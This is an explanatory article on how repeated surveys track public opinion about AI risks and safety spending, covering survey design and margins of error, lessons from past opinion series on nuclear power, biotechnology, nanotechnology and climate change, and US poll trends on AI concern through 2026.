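# Using repeated public opinion surveys to track attitudes toward advanced AI risks and safety spending

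## What is a tracking survey, and what can it show that a single poll cannot?

A tracking survey repeats the same questions at intervals to measure change. Each round of interviews is called a wave. Researchers have long used such surveys to follow unemployment, voting and presidential approval, and in recent years they have also used them to study attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI). They ask people how much AI worries them, what benefits they expect from it, how governments should regulate it and whether more money should go into making it safe.

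Much of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems change from year to year, which makes opinion about AI hard to track, because a question with the same wording can refer to different systems in different years. AI safety spending is money that governments or companies spend on research, testing and oversight meant to prevent serious harm from AI.

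Policymakers want these measurements so that regulation can respond to the public, campaign groups want them to advocate effectively, and developers want them to inform product decisions, according to *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI. For many of these purposes, how opinion changes over time matters more than its level at any one point. A government weighing a new law, for example, would like to know whether public support for the law will outlast the scandal that prompted it. The review also cautions against reading too much into the answers, since a person's attitude toward AI may have little effect on how they vote or behave.

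Trackers of AI opinion were rare until recently. The German project MeMo:KI interviewed about a thousand people in monthly rounds between 2020 and 2024, and a British ministry ran a tracker from 2019 to 2022. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running tracker of AI attitudes in the United States.

A single poll measures opinion on one date. If 54% of people say that AI worries them, that poll alone can't show whether the figure is rising or falling. A pollster could ask people what they thought a year ago, but memory is unreliable for this, so it is better to have asked them at the time. *Longitudinal Surveys* (Datta, O’Muircheartaigh and Scherpf, 2020) gives the example of having to recall what you thought of the president's performance on the first of March.

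### Two designs

A tracking survey can be a repeated cross-section, in which researchers interview a new sample of the same population in each wave, or a panel, in which the same people answer repeatedly.

To see the drawback of this choice, suppose 1,000 people say in January whether AI worries them, and the same 1,000 answer again in July.

| | Worried in July | Not worried in July | Total in January |
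|---|---|---|---|
| Worried in January | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Not worried in January | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total in July | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Half the group is worried in January and half in July, so the net change is zero, even though ten per cent of the group stopped worrying and another ten per cent started. A repeated cross-section would give only the totals at the edges of the table, subject to some sampling error, and the result would naturally be reported as no change. With the panel, a researcher can also see the gross change, which is that 200 people, or one in five, gave a different answer the second time, and can look up who they were.

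In their handbook chapter *Longitudinal Surveys*, Hillygus and Snell (2015) note that polls typically find about 5% of American voters undecided at any moment, while panels show that it is not always the same 5%. They also point to the steep rise in American support for same-sex marriage. If each survey uses a fresh sample, it is hard to tell how much of that rise came from people changing their minds and how much from younger people replacing older ones.

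Some of the 200 switchers may not have changed their minds, because people with no firm view can answer differently on different days. Hillygus and Snell cite a reanalysis of early American election panels that traced much of the apparent instability in voters' preferences to unreliable questions. With only two waves, a researcher cannot tell a real change of mind from an unreliable answer. A third wave helps because the researcher can use some of the waves to estimate how reliable the question is, then correct the comparison between the others. Lipps (2021) warns in *Panel surveys* that a panel may need at least three waves to yield usable data and that it costs more than a repeated cross-section.

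Besides being cheaper, a repeated cross-section includes people who have just entered the population, such as those who turned 18 since the last wave. A panel recruited years ago leaves them out unless someone adds them. Fresh samples are therefore often better for measuring whether opinion has changed in the public as a whole, provided that the pollster keeps the sampling and the wording the same.

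The AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) is an example of a tracking survey from the United States. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) asked 1,232 adults in late 2021 and 1,169 others in the spring of 2023 the same questions. They excluded anyone who had taken part in the previous wave. They also left the names of most current AI products out of the main questionnaire, because a question about GPT-3, a well-known language model in 2021, might mean little to respondents a few years later.

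### Who answers, and who keeps answering

Either design can give misleading results if the respondents don't represent the population. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random, and every member of the population has a known chance of selection. An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up to take surveys, usually online and for some reward. Each person's chance of selection is unknown, and opt-in samples bring errors of their own that can distort a trend. They are still the norm in surveys about AI. Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of AI surveys from 2014 to 2023 and found that, of 112 studies, only 18% used probability samples. Another 39% used quotas or adjustments to make an online sample more representative, and 43% recruited online and did neither.

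Pollsters correct part of the mismatch by weighting, or counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits. In the common method, called raking, the pollster adjusts the weights to match the population's mix of ages, then education, then income and so on. Each adjustment slightly upsets the earlier ones, so the pollster repeats the steps until all the traits match. AIMS, which recruited from commercial survey panels, balanced its samples on age, gender, race, income and education and then raked them. But weighting only works on traits the pollster has measured, and the census doesn't record enthusiasm for technology, so pollsters have no census figure to match.

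The word "panel" can be confusing because commercial firms also use it for their standing pools of willing respondents, which pollsters can use for one-off polls as well as true panel studies. Pollsters can also build a pool by random selection. *What is the American Trends Panel (ATP)?*, from the polling organisation Pew Research Center, describes one such pool of more than 10,000 American adults who take Pew's surveys frequently.

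One problem with interviewing the same people repeatedly is attrition, which means that some drop out. The American National Election Studies lost 36% of a panel in less than a year of monthly interviews in 2008 and 2009. Hillygus and Snell report that younger people, people who live alone and people with little interest in the subject are more likely to leave, so attrition can bias the sample as well as shrink it. In a panel about AI, people with little interest in AI would tend to leave first, and average interest among those who stayed would rise even if no individual had changed. Demographic weights are unlikely to correct this fully. To check for the bias, researchers can compare the remaining members with a refreshment sample, which is a new random sample that answers the same questionnaire at the same time.

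The other problem is panel conditioning, in which taking part in earlier waves changes later answers. A respondent who has spent twenty minutes on questions about AI and human extinction may start to notice news stories on the subject, or may learn which answers lead to many follow-up questions and avoid them. In a study of the 1964 American election, a researcher attributed a seven-point rise in the share who later reported voting to the pre-election interview. Some of that rise may have been due to attrition, since people who don't care about politics skip the second interview, and Hillygus and Snell stress that the two effects are hard to tell apart.

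Conditioning does not always appear. For Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021), researchers gave some panel members several more surveys than others, compared new recruits with longer-standing members, and checked voting records from before and after people joined. They concluded that conditioning was not adding significant error to the panel's estimates. This is reassuring for a large panel that covers many subjects, but it is weaker evidence about a small panel asked about AI every month, because conditioning seems more common when interviews are a month or less apart.

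### How big a change has to be

Even a perfectly run survey misses the true figure by some chance amount. For a random sample of about 1,000 people, the usual 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. The margin on the change between two polls is larger because both polls contain chance error, but news reports often mistakenly use the single-poll margin. Franklin (2002) explains in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls* that if two independent polls have the same margin, the margin on the change is about 1.41 times as large (the square root of two). In his example, President George W. Bush's approval rating was 36% in a January 2007 poll of about 1,000 adults and 32% in another poll in February. The margin on the change was 4.15 points, so the four-point fall just missed statistical significance.

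Franklin's formula assumes simple random samples. Weighting makes matters worse, since a few heavily weighted people can swing the result. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, d, the factor by which weighting and other features of the sample inflate the variance. With d in place, the standard error of a change between two independent waves is

√( d × [ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ] )

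where p₁ and p₂ are the shares giving the answer in each wave, as proportions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people interviewed. Multiplying the result by 1.96 gives the 95% margin.

In an invented example, worry about AI rises from 50% to 54%, with 1,000 people in each wave and a design effect of 1.5. The two terms in the square brackets are 0.000250 and 0.000248. Their sum, multiplied by 1.5, is about 0.00075, and its square root is 0.027. The margin is therefore about 5.4 points. The four-point rise could easily be chance, so these two waves don't establish that worry has grown. Reducing the margin to four points would take about 1,800 people in each wave.

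Suppose instead that the pollster had interviewed the same 1,000 people both times. If the first wave happened to include too many worried people, the second would too, and much of the error would cancel when one figure was subtracted from the other. Cantwell, in *Rotation Designs and Composite Estimation in Sample Surveys*, a paper from the US Census Bureau, shows that the variance of the change falls by twice the correlation between the two estimates times the product of their standard errors. With a correlation of 0.6, as in the table of 1,000 people above, the margin of error drops from 5.4 points to about 3.4, so the same four-point rise now exceeds it. To match that precision with fresh samples, the pollster would need 2,500 people per wave.

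The gain from re-interviewing the same people depends on how consistently they answer. Cantwell gives 0.8 as a realistic correlation for being employed, about 0.5 for being unemployed, and 0.2 or even zero for some other characteristics. At 0.2, the panel in this example would have a margin of 4.8 points, hardly better than fresh samples. Re-interviewing people therefore helps little on questions where they have no settled view.

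Some surveys keep part of the sample and replace the rest each time. In the US government's monthly labour survey, a household takes part for four months, rests for eight and returns for four. Because the waves share households, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals*, tells users not to test a change between two dates with its published standard errors unless the dates are at least 17 months apart. The same caution applies to AI trackers that draw every wave from the same standing pool of respondents.

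In the AIMS survey, the share of Americans who agreed that AI may be harmful to them personally rose from 50.7% in 2021 to 58.7% in 2023. That eight-point rise is well above the margin of error for the change, which would be 4.9 points with an assumed design effect of 1.5, though this calculation treats recruits from commercial panels as if they were a random sample. Long questionnaires can also produce false positives. The main AIMS survey has 86 questions, and if opinion had not moved on any of them, a 95% test would still be expected to flag about four as changed. Anthis and colleagues adjusted for this, and nearly all of their significant changes remained significant.

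A change in a small subgroup must be much larger to be distinguished from sampling error. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives a margin of 8 points for a subgroup of about 160 people. For a change between two independent waves, the margin rises to 11 points, before any design effect. According to the same guide, several polls that move in one direction can be good evidence of a trend even when no two consecutive polls differ by more than the margin of error.

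### What an AI tracker measures

"Attitudes toward AI" covers at least seven different things, and a tracker may follow any of them. The questions below are invented.

| What is measured | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Awareness | How much have you heard or read about AI? |
| Worry | How worried are you that AI will do serious harm? |
| Perceived benefit | How much good will AI do for people like you? |
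| Estimated probability of catastrophe | What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that AI will cause human extinction this century? |
| Policy preference | Should the law require safety tests before a company releases an AI system? |
| Spending preference | Should the government spend more on AI safety, less, or the same as now? |
| Salience (how much the issue weighs compared with others) | What is the most important problem facing the country? |

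Different attitudes toward AI can change separately. Worry and perceived benefit, for instance, aren't two ends of one scale. In a British government survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% thought the two were equal. A person in that last group may expect a great deal of both or very little of either.

Worry about an AI catastrophe is also different from a belief about how probable it is. Someone who puts the chance at 2% may worry more than someone who puts it at 30%. In a supplementary AIMS survey in 2023, 47.9% of respondents agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems, so at least 5% must have agreed with both. Agreeing with a statement about extinction is evidently less precise than estimating its probability.

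Salience is the easiest to overstate. In the same survey, 72.4% agreed that the safety of AI is one of the most important issues in the world today. Respondents could agree without ranking AI against other issues, and could still vote based on grocery prices. Spending preferences are similarly hard to interpret, because respondents can support more money for AI safety without saying what should get less.

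## What did repeated surveys show about nuclear technology, biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change?

Researchers were tracking public opinion on nuclear technology, biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change long before anyone tracked it on AI. Their surveys offer some evidence on questions that now come up about AI: how long an accident affects opinion, whether people judge a technology as a whole or one use at a time, whether familiarity increases support, and when opinion divides by party.

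### Nuclear technology and the effect of accidents

In 1993 researchers at the University of New Mexico began surveying Americans about nuclear security, with money from Sandia National Laboratories, a government laboratory that works on nuclear weapons. *Public perspectives of nuclear weapons in the post-cold war environment* (Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke, Sandia National Laboratories, 1994) reports the first wave, which covered 1,301 members of the public, 1,155 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists and 1,226 technical staff at four national laboratories. Most people in each group thought that the end of the Cold War had made nuclear war, the spread of nuclear weapons and nuclear terrorism more likely. All three groups also gave substantial support to spending more on weapons safety and on preventing proliferation and nuclear terrorism. This agreement is notable because the Union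 has long criticised American nuclear weapons policy, while the laboratories belong to the department that builds the weapons.

The series continued in the autumn of 1995 with a survey of 2,490 members of the public. Herron and Jenkins-Smith compared their answers with those from 1993 in *Evolving perceptions of security*. In 1997 the researchers added samples of scientists and state legislators, which they describe in *Public Perspectives on Nuclear Security* (1998). By 2011 they had moved most of the work online. In *US Public Perspectives on Security*, Herron, Jenkins-Smith and Silva (2012) report on 2,610 people who answered online in May 2011 and 648 who answered a shorter version by telephone.

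Researchers had expected Americans to attach less importance to nuclear weapons as the Cold War receded, but Americans' average rating of the importance of keeping the weapons rose from 6.59 in 1993 to 7.65 in 2011, on a scale from zero to ten. Most of that rise had happened by 1999, when the interviews were still done by telephone, as Sandia explained in *Citizens believe world is more dangerous today than during Cold War*. The later move to the internet therefore can't explain most of the rise.

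The 2001 wave began on 12 September, the day after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington. How long the shift in opinion lasted depended on the question. The rated importance of keeping nuclear weapons jumped to 7.75, but by 2003 it had dropped to 7.30, below its level before the attacks. Fear of terrorism faded more slowly. By 2011 it had fallen about 18% from its peak but was still well above where it started. The share who said the world was more dangerous for the United States than during the Cold War rose from 64% in 1999 to 76% just after the attacks, and was 78% ten years later. However, the researchers didn't ask this question between 2001 and 2010, so the share could have fallen and risen again.

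The same team surveyed opinion on nuclear power in June 2010, nine months before an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the reactors at Fukushima in Japan. They surveyed a new sample of 2,005 Americans in June 2011, 81 days after the disaster. Ratings of four risks, such as a large release of radiation from an American plant, barely changed, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But ratings of four benefits each fell by about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale: reliability, energy independence, lower greenhouse gas emissions, and less mining and drilling. All four drops were significant. Support for more nuclear generation fell by 10 to 11%. A survey with questions only about risk would have missed nearly all of these changes.

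Herron and colleagues also asked people directly how Fukushima had affected their support for nuclear power. Among respondents, 42% said it had no effect, 40% said it had reduced their support, and 18% said it had increased it. These figures are weaker evidence than the comparison of survey waves, because the question reminded people of the disaster before asking them to judge how it had affected their views.

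Comparing survey waves from before and after an event also needs care, because opinion may already have been changing. Among people who doubted that greenhouse gases cause warming, the share of future energy they wanted from nuclear power was 29% in 2009, 24% in 2010 and 22% in 2011, so most of the fall came before the Fukushima accident. Among people who accepted the link, the share went from 20% to 19% to 16%, and most of the fall came after the accident. Someone who had only the 2010 and 2011 waves would have blamed the accident for the decline in both groups.

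Sources disagree somewhat about the effect of the earlier accident at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, in 1986. Herron and colleagues write that it had less direct impact on American attitudes than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, perhaps because it was so far away. But the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Nuclear Energy* discusses a longer poll series in which opposition to building new plants spiked after both Chernobyl and Fukushima. These findings may be compatible, because attitudes toward expansion may be the most responsive to accidents. Support for new capacity also moved more than perceived risk did in the 2011 survey. Expansion was already unpopular before Chernobyl, when fewer than 30% of Americans favoured new plants.

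After a serious AI accident, a tracker could test for the same pattern by asking separately about risks, benefits and further development. It would need a wave from shortly before the accident and several afterwards. The Fukushima comparison has only one wave afterwards, so it can't show how long the effect lasted. Interest faded quickly. Google searches for "nuclear waste" rose for about a week and then fell back toward their earlier level over the following weeks, but people can lose interest in a subject without returning to their earlier opinions about it.

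### Biotechnology and its applications

The longest record of opinion on biotechnology comes from the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys, which usually interview about a thousand people per country and covered the subject in seven waves from 1991 to 2010. BioWorld, a trade news service, reported that an index of optimism about biotechnology fell steeply between 1991 and 1999 and then began to recover in the years up to 2005. Optimism about computers and solar energy stayed high and stable over the same period, so Europeans had not simply become less optimistic about technology in general.

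By February 2010, 53% of respondents expected biotechnology to have a positive effect and 20% expected a negative one, according to the Eurobarometer summary. That survey covered 32 countries, while the European Community had twelve members in 1991. A trend over those years can be read as a change in opinion only if it compares the same countries throughout.

*Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (Gaskell, Stares and colleagues, 2010) attributes the low point to a wider crisis of confidence in technology and its regulators in the 1990s, brought on by events such as the spread of mad cow disease and the contamination of blood supplies. Neither involved genetic engineering. If this explanation is right, scandals in one field can damage trust in another, and a tracker of AI opinion could pick up anger about, say, social media companies. That would be hard to detect unless the survey also measured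 trust in regulators and in other technologies, as the Eurobarometer did.

The recovery was also uneven. George Gaskell of the London School of Economics, who coordinated the analysis of the 2005 wave, wrote in Issues Online's *Biotechnology* that confidence in medical and industrial biotechnology was growing while opposition to genetically modified (GM) food continued. Views on GM food were still entrenched five years later. The benefits people expected mattered a great deal, as with Fukushima, so risk alone doesn't explain the difference. Europeans saw gene therapy as risky, as BioWorld reported, but supported it because they thought the benefits were worth it.

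The biotechnology surveys are therefore fairly good evidence that people judge applications as well as the technology behind them. Average support for biotechnology could rise while opposition to GM crops stayed the same, and average support for AI could hide similar differences between medical diagnosis, policing and weapons. Researchers can test this by asking about both AI in general and a fixed list of uses in each survey.

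The analogy is limited, though, because a government can approve a gene therapy and ban a GM crop as separate products, while a single frontier AI system may help one user understand a diagnosis and another break into a computer. Someone may like the first use and fear the second, so a survey has to ask separately whether a company should be allowed to build the system.

### Nanotechnology and familiarity

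In the 2010 Eurobarometer, 55% of respondents had never heard of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at roughly the scale of molecules. Promoters of a new technology often see such unfamiliarity as the main obstacle. Under the familiarity hypothesis, support grows as people learn more about a technology.

Hart Research Associates, an American polling firm, asked about nanotechnology every year from 2006 to 2009, and people who already knew more about it were more optimistic. In 2008 the pollsters also gave respondents some information and then asked again how the risks compared with the benefits. Priest and Greenhalgh (2011) report the results in *Nanotechnology as an experiment in democracy*.

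| View of nanotechnology | Before the information | After the information |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 48% | 9% |
| Risks and benefits about equal | 25% | 38% |
| Benefits outweigh risks | 20% | 30% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 6% | 23% |

Information mainly led people without an opinion to form one, and many of these new opinions were unfavourable. Optimists outnumbered pessimists by more than three to one beforehand, but by only about 1.3 to one afterwards. The simplest explanation for the earlier pattern, which Priest and Greenhalgh also suggest, is that people who like technology read more about it, so enthusiasm leads to familiarity rather than the other way round.

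The same information can also move people in different directions. In an online experiment with 1,800 people, released by the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, participants who learned more about nanotechnology tended to adopt whatever view fitted their political and cultural leanings. Gaskell described Europeans in 2005 as better informed about biotechnology than fifteen years earlier, yet most still opposed GM food. This evidence counts against the familiarity hypothesis, at least in its simple form.

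Scientists know the technology in their field about as well as anyone, so their views are another test of how familiarity affects attitudes. Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, put identically worded questions to 1,015 American adults by telephone and to 363 leading nanotechnology researchers by post. The researchers were more optimistic about the benefits and less worried about five of seven possible drawbacks, including loss of privacy and loss of jobs, but they were more worried about pollution and new health problems. More than 30% of the researchers were concerned about health, compared with 20% of the public, according to Patheos' *Nanotech* (2007). Dietram Scheufele, the lead author, explained that the scientists were pointing to a lack of research rather than to known harms.

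Unlike the American study, the Swiss study *Risks and nanotechnology* (Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues, 2007) found the public more concerned than the experts, which is also the usual pattern for nuclear energy and GM food. It surveyed 375 members of the public and a convenience sample of only 46 experts. The American study deserves more weight, but it too was a single survey and cannot show whether attitudes changed.

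To watch opinions form, Susanna Priest and her colleagues recruited 76 South Carolinians from churches, a chamber of commerce, an environmental group, a day-care centre and similar places. The researchers interviewed the participants at length and surveyed them four times between the summer of 2007 and the autumn of 2009. The 34 who remained at the end were better educated and had higher incomes than those who had left. Their average rating of nanotechnology's risks on a five-point scale was 2.98, 3.23, 2.99 and 3.16 in the four surveys, and their average rating of its benefits went from 3.85 to 3.99. Priest and Greenhalgh found no statistically significant change on any of 22 questions and concluded that public opinion on a complex technology can be stable and reasonable.

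The finding of "no significant change" is weak evidence of stability because the panel was so small. One of the larger changes was in the perceived need for regulation to protect human health, which rose by 0.41 points. Priest and Greenhalgh tested it with a one-way analysis of variance, which ordinarily treats each wave as a sample of different people. The published statistics imply that answers to this question had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. With 34 different people in each wave, the 95% margin of error on a change between two waves would be about 0.43 points. If the same person's answers had a correlation of 0.5 between waves, the margin would be about 0.30 points, and the rise would exceed it. That wouldn't prove much either, since about one question in 22 should exceed its margin by chance. Priest and Greenhalgh also acknowledge that the interviews may have settled people's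 views before the surveys began.

Hart's national polls give better evidence of stability, at least for awareness. In 2006, 30% of Americans had heard "a lot" or "some" about nanotechnology, and in 2009 the figure was 31%. Priest, Lane and colleagues (2011), in *Envisioning Emerging Nanotechnologies*, interpret the case as one of risk attenuation, in which institutions and the media play a risk down instead of amplifying it. Nothing very bad had happened, and the news contained little conflict. The case therefore shows what happens to opinion on a technology when hardly anyone is arguing about it, which is unlikely to be true of AI.

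### Climate change and political division

Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities have surveyed Americans about climate change since 2008, and had completed 34 waves by the end of April 2026. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) explains that each wave samples from a standing pool of people whom the polling company Ipsos recruits at random. Until the end of 2018, nobody could take part twice. Since 2019, people may take part again if they sat out the two previous waves, and 298 of the 1,068 respondents in April 2026 had answered before.

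| Wave | Interviews | "Very worried" | "Very" or "somewhat worried" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2008 | 2,164 | below 22% | 63% |
| January 2010 | 1,001 | 12% | 50% |
| October 2017 | 1,304 | 22% | 63% |
| September 2021 | 1,006 | 35% | 70% |
| April 2026 | 1,068 | 29% | 66% |

The early figures come from *American opinion cools on global warming* (2010), which summarizes the second wave, and from Yale/George Mason University's *Global Warming's Six Americas* (2010), which sorts Americans into six groups by their views. The 2017 figures come from YubaNet (2017), and Zhang reported the 2021 figures on the news site Truthout.

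The share fell 13 points between the first two waves. The margin on that change would be about 4.5 points with an assumed design effect of 1.5, so the drop was not an accident of sampling. In separate surveys by Herron and colleagues, the share of Americans who thought that greenhouse gases were raising temperatures fell from 73% in 2009 to 66% in 2010. The decline is much more likely to be real because two teams found it using different questions and samples. Neither series shows why it happened. Between the Yale team's first two waves, unemployment rose steeply and hackers stole and released climate scientists' emails, and a repeated cross-section can't separate the effects of the two.

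The later figures show how the choice of endpoints can mislead. Total worry was the same in 2017 as in 2008, so a researcher with only those two waves would have reported no change and missed both the slump and the recovery. Since 2021, total worry has fallen by four points, which is within the margin of error, and the share who are very worried has fallen by six, which is slightly outside it. But 2021 was a record high, and record highs are partly due to chance, so some fall was likely even if opinion hadn't changed.

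Most Americans have also continued to say that global warming worries them, even as they hear about it less often in the media. Leiserowitz and colleagues report that the share who hear about it in the media at least once a month has dropped from a high of 57% to 39%.

In Gallup's March 2026 survey, 44% of Americans worried "a great deal" about climate change, close to the record of 46% in 2020, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026). In the Yale and George Mason survey a month later, 29% were "very worried". The wording differs, so the levels aren't comparable, and combining the two series would show a false drop in concern.

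The Gallup results also divide sharply by party. In 2011, Herron and colleagues similarly found that political ideology separated believers in the greenhouse effect from doubters more clearly than age or sex did. A national average can hide this kind of division. Suppose two equally large parties start with 65% and 55% of their members worried, and end with 85% and 35%. The average is 60% both times, though the gap between the parties has grown from 10 to 50 percentage points.

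The Yale series can't show when the parties first separated, because climate change was already a partisan issue in 2008. Nanotechnology did not divide Americans in this way during the years of Priest's panel, although the online experiment suggests that it could have. Perhaps the public divides only after politicians and the media take sides, but two cases can't establish that. Surveys about AI could test the idea if they start before any partisan split, include enough people from each party in every wave, and record when party leaders take positions.

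### How AI differs as an object of study

American reactors were much the same in June 2011 as in June 2010, so any change in opinion between those dates was about the same technology. Frontier AI changes more between surveys. Between the AIMS waves of 2021 and 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that made AI part of many people's daily lives. Anthis and colleagues mostly left product names out of their questions, but this can't hold constant what people imagine when they read "AI". A rise in worry might mean that people had grown more worried about the same systems, or that they were now judging more powerful ones. To help separate the two, a survey could describe a specific ability in the same words in every wave, or ask each time what people had in mind when they answered.

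People also use AI while they are judging it. Familiarity with nanotechnology meant having heard of it, and few people have worked with a reactor or a gene therapy, but familiarity with AI can mean using a chatbot for an hour a day. This makes the familiarity hypothesis more interesting to test, but comparing users with non-users would have the same problem as Hart's polls, because enthusiasts probably start using AI first. A panel could do better by recording people's attitudes before they start using AI, then comparing how attitudes change among new users and among people who still don't use it. The panel should cover several kinds of risk, since people learn very little about the chance of a catastrophe from using a chatbot that writes good emails.

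The last difference is how much experts agree. Leiserowitz and colleagues cite reviews in which 90 to 100% of climate scientists accept that humans are causing global warming. They can therefore ask whether Americans know that most scientists think warming is happening, and count the 54% who do as correctly informed. AI specialists give very different estimates of the probability of a catastrophe, so if the public becomes more worried, nobody can use expert consensus to judge whether it has become better or worse informed. The first nuclear survey is a more useful model here. Its researchers sampled a critical advocacy group and the government's own laboratories separately, which let readers see where the two agreed rather than a single average of expert opinion.

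## How have views of AI's risks and benefits changed, and can surveys say why?

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) provides an early baseline. It reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, run through YouGov, a polling company with a large opt-in pool of respondents. Of those surveyed, 41% supported the development of AI, 22% opposed it, 28% were neutral, and 10% said they didn't know.

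It is hard to say how far opinion has moved since then, because the later surveys that come closest use different questions. Jones (2026), in *Support for AI Development*, describes two of them. Every week from 2020 to 2022, he asked Americans how much they opposed or supported the development of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average in April 2022 was 4.48, about half a point above neutral. In April 2024 he started a daily survey that asks people how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", and the first month's average was a full point above neutral. Support may have grown over those two years, which include the release of ChatGPT, or people may be more willing to agree with a favourable statement than to choose "support" over "oppose". We can't tell from these two series which explanation is right, so questions that stayed the same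 provide better evidence.

### Questions that stayed the same

Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The wording has stayed the same except for a small difference in 2021. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The latest wave surveyed 3,488 people in the last full week of June 2026.

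| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern rose by 15 points in five years, and 14 of those points came between 2022 and 2023. The national figure has hardly changed since. Between 2023 and 2026, however, concern rose 13 points among people under 30 and fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, changes that roughly cancel in the national total. If each age group had 600 interviews per wave and the design effect were 1.5, the margin of error on such a change would be about 7 points, so neither looks like chance. Pew's analysis concentrates on the young, although the fall in the older group is almost as large.

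The gap in concern between Republicans and Democrats closed over the same years. Republicans had been more concerned since 2021, but the share who were concerned fell nine points between 2023 and 2025, while concern among Democrats grew. By June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were concerned.

Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University shows a dip in negative views of AI that Pew's does not. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, so both surveys show young adults becoming more negative about AI.

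Quinnipiac University's telephone polls recorded a steep rise over a similar period. Birnbaum reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives in March 2026, up from 44% in April 2025. By September the figure was 53%, according to Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The March poll had a published margin of 3.3 points, which implies a margin of about 4.7 points on a change between two such polls. The 11-point rise is therefore real, but the later two-point fall could easily be chance.

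YouGov's negative figures rose even faster for a while. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June. In March 2026 YouGov (2026) again found 47%, but with different answer options, including "equally positive and negative", which 27% of people chose. The negative share might have been higher or lower with the old options, so the identical figures don't show that opinion had stopped changing.

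In the AIMS survey, Anthis and colleagues found that the share of Americans who agreed that AI may harm future generations rose from 69.2% in 2021 to 74.7% in 2023. The share who thought it may harm people in the United States rose from 64.5% to 70.4%. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asks people in its Pulse survey how much they worry about AI's impact on their lives and on society. In the second wave, which had about 5,600 respondents and ran from February to April 2025, worry was higher than in two surveys from 2023 but almost the same as in the first wave, in the summer of 2024, and 56% of people still worried only a little or not at all.

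Rethink Priorities summarises these changes with the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a random person from the later wave is more worried than a random person from the earlier one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 means no change. The figure was 0.59 from April 2023 to early 2025 and 0.51 between the two Pulse waves. The write-up wrongly says the first figure means that 59% of Americans would report more worry than they would have two years earlier. The statistic compares pairs of different people, so it could reach 0.59 even if far fewer than 59% of individuals had changed their minds.

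| Series | Measure | Sample | Latest size | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | Random standing pool | 3,488 | 37% (2021), 52% (June 2026) | +15 |
| Gallup | More harm than good | Standing panel | – | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) | –1 since 2023 |
| Quinnipiac University | More harm than good in daily life | Telephone | 1,397 (March 2026) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) | +9 |
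| Anthis and colleagues | May harm future generations | Opt-in with quotas | 1,169 | 69.2% (2021), 74.7% (2023) | +5.5 |
| Rethink Priorities | Worry "a fair amount" | Weighted sample of adults | about 5,600 | 27% (2024), 29% (2025) | +2 |
| YouGov | Negative effects on society | Opt-in | 1,112 | 34% (December 2024), 47% (June 2025) | +13 |
| Jones | Support for development, from –3 to +3 | Opt-in | 11 a day | 0.99 (spring 2024), 0.46 (May 2026) | –0.53 |

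Most of these results fit a pattern in which concern rose sharply by 2023, levelled off or partly eased, and then began rising again in the first half of 2025. Pew's national figure is the exception, since it clearly shows the first rise but barely shows the second.

### Benefits, use and jobs

Only a minority of Americans now expect AI to do more good than harm, and the size of that minority depends on the answer options. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 9% said AI does more good than harm, and 52% said it does equal amounts of both. In Quinnipiac's September poll, which offered only "more good" or "more harm", 34% expected more good. Evidently, many people in Gallup's middle group would pick a side if they had no middle option. People also remain hopeful about particular uses of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll that found pessimism about AI in general but optimism about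 medical discoveries.

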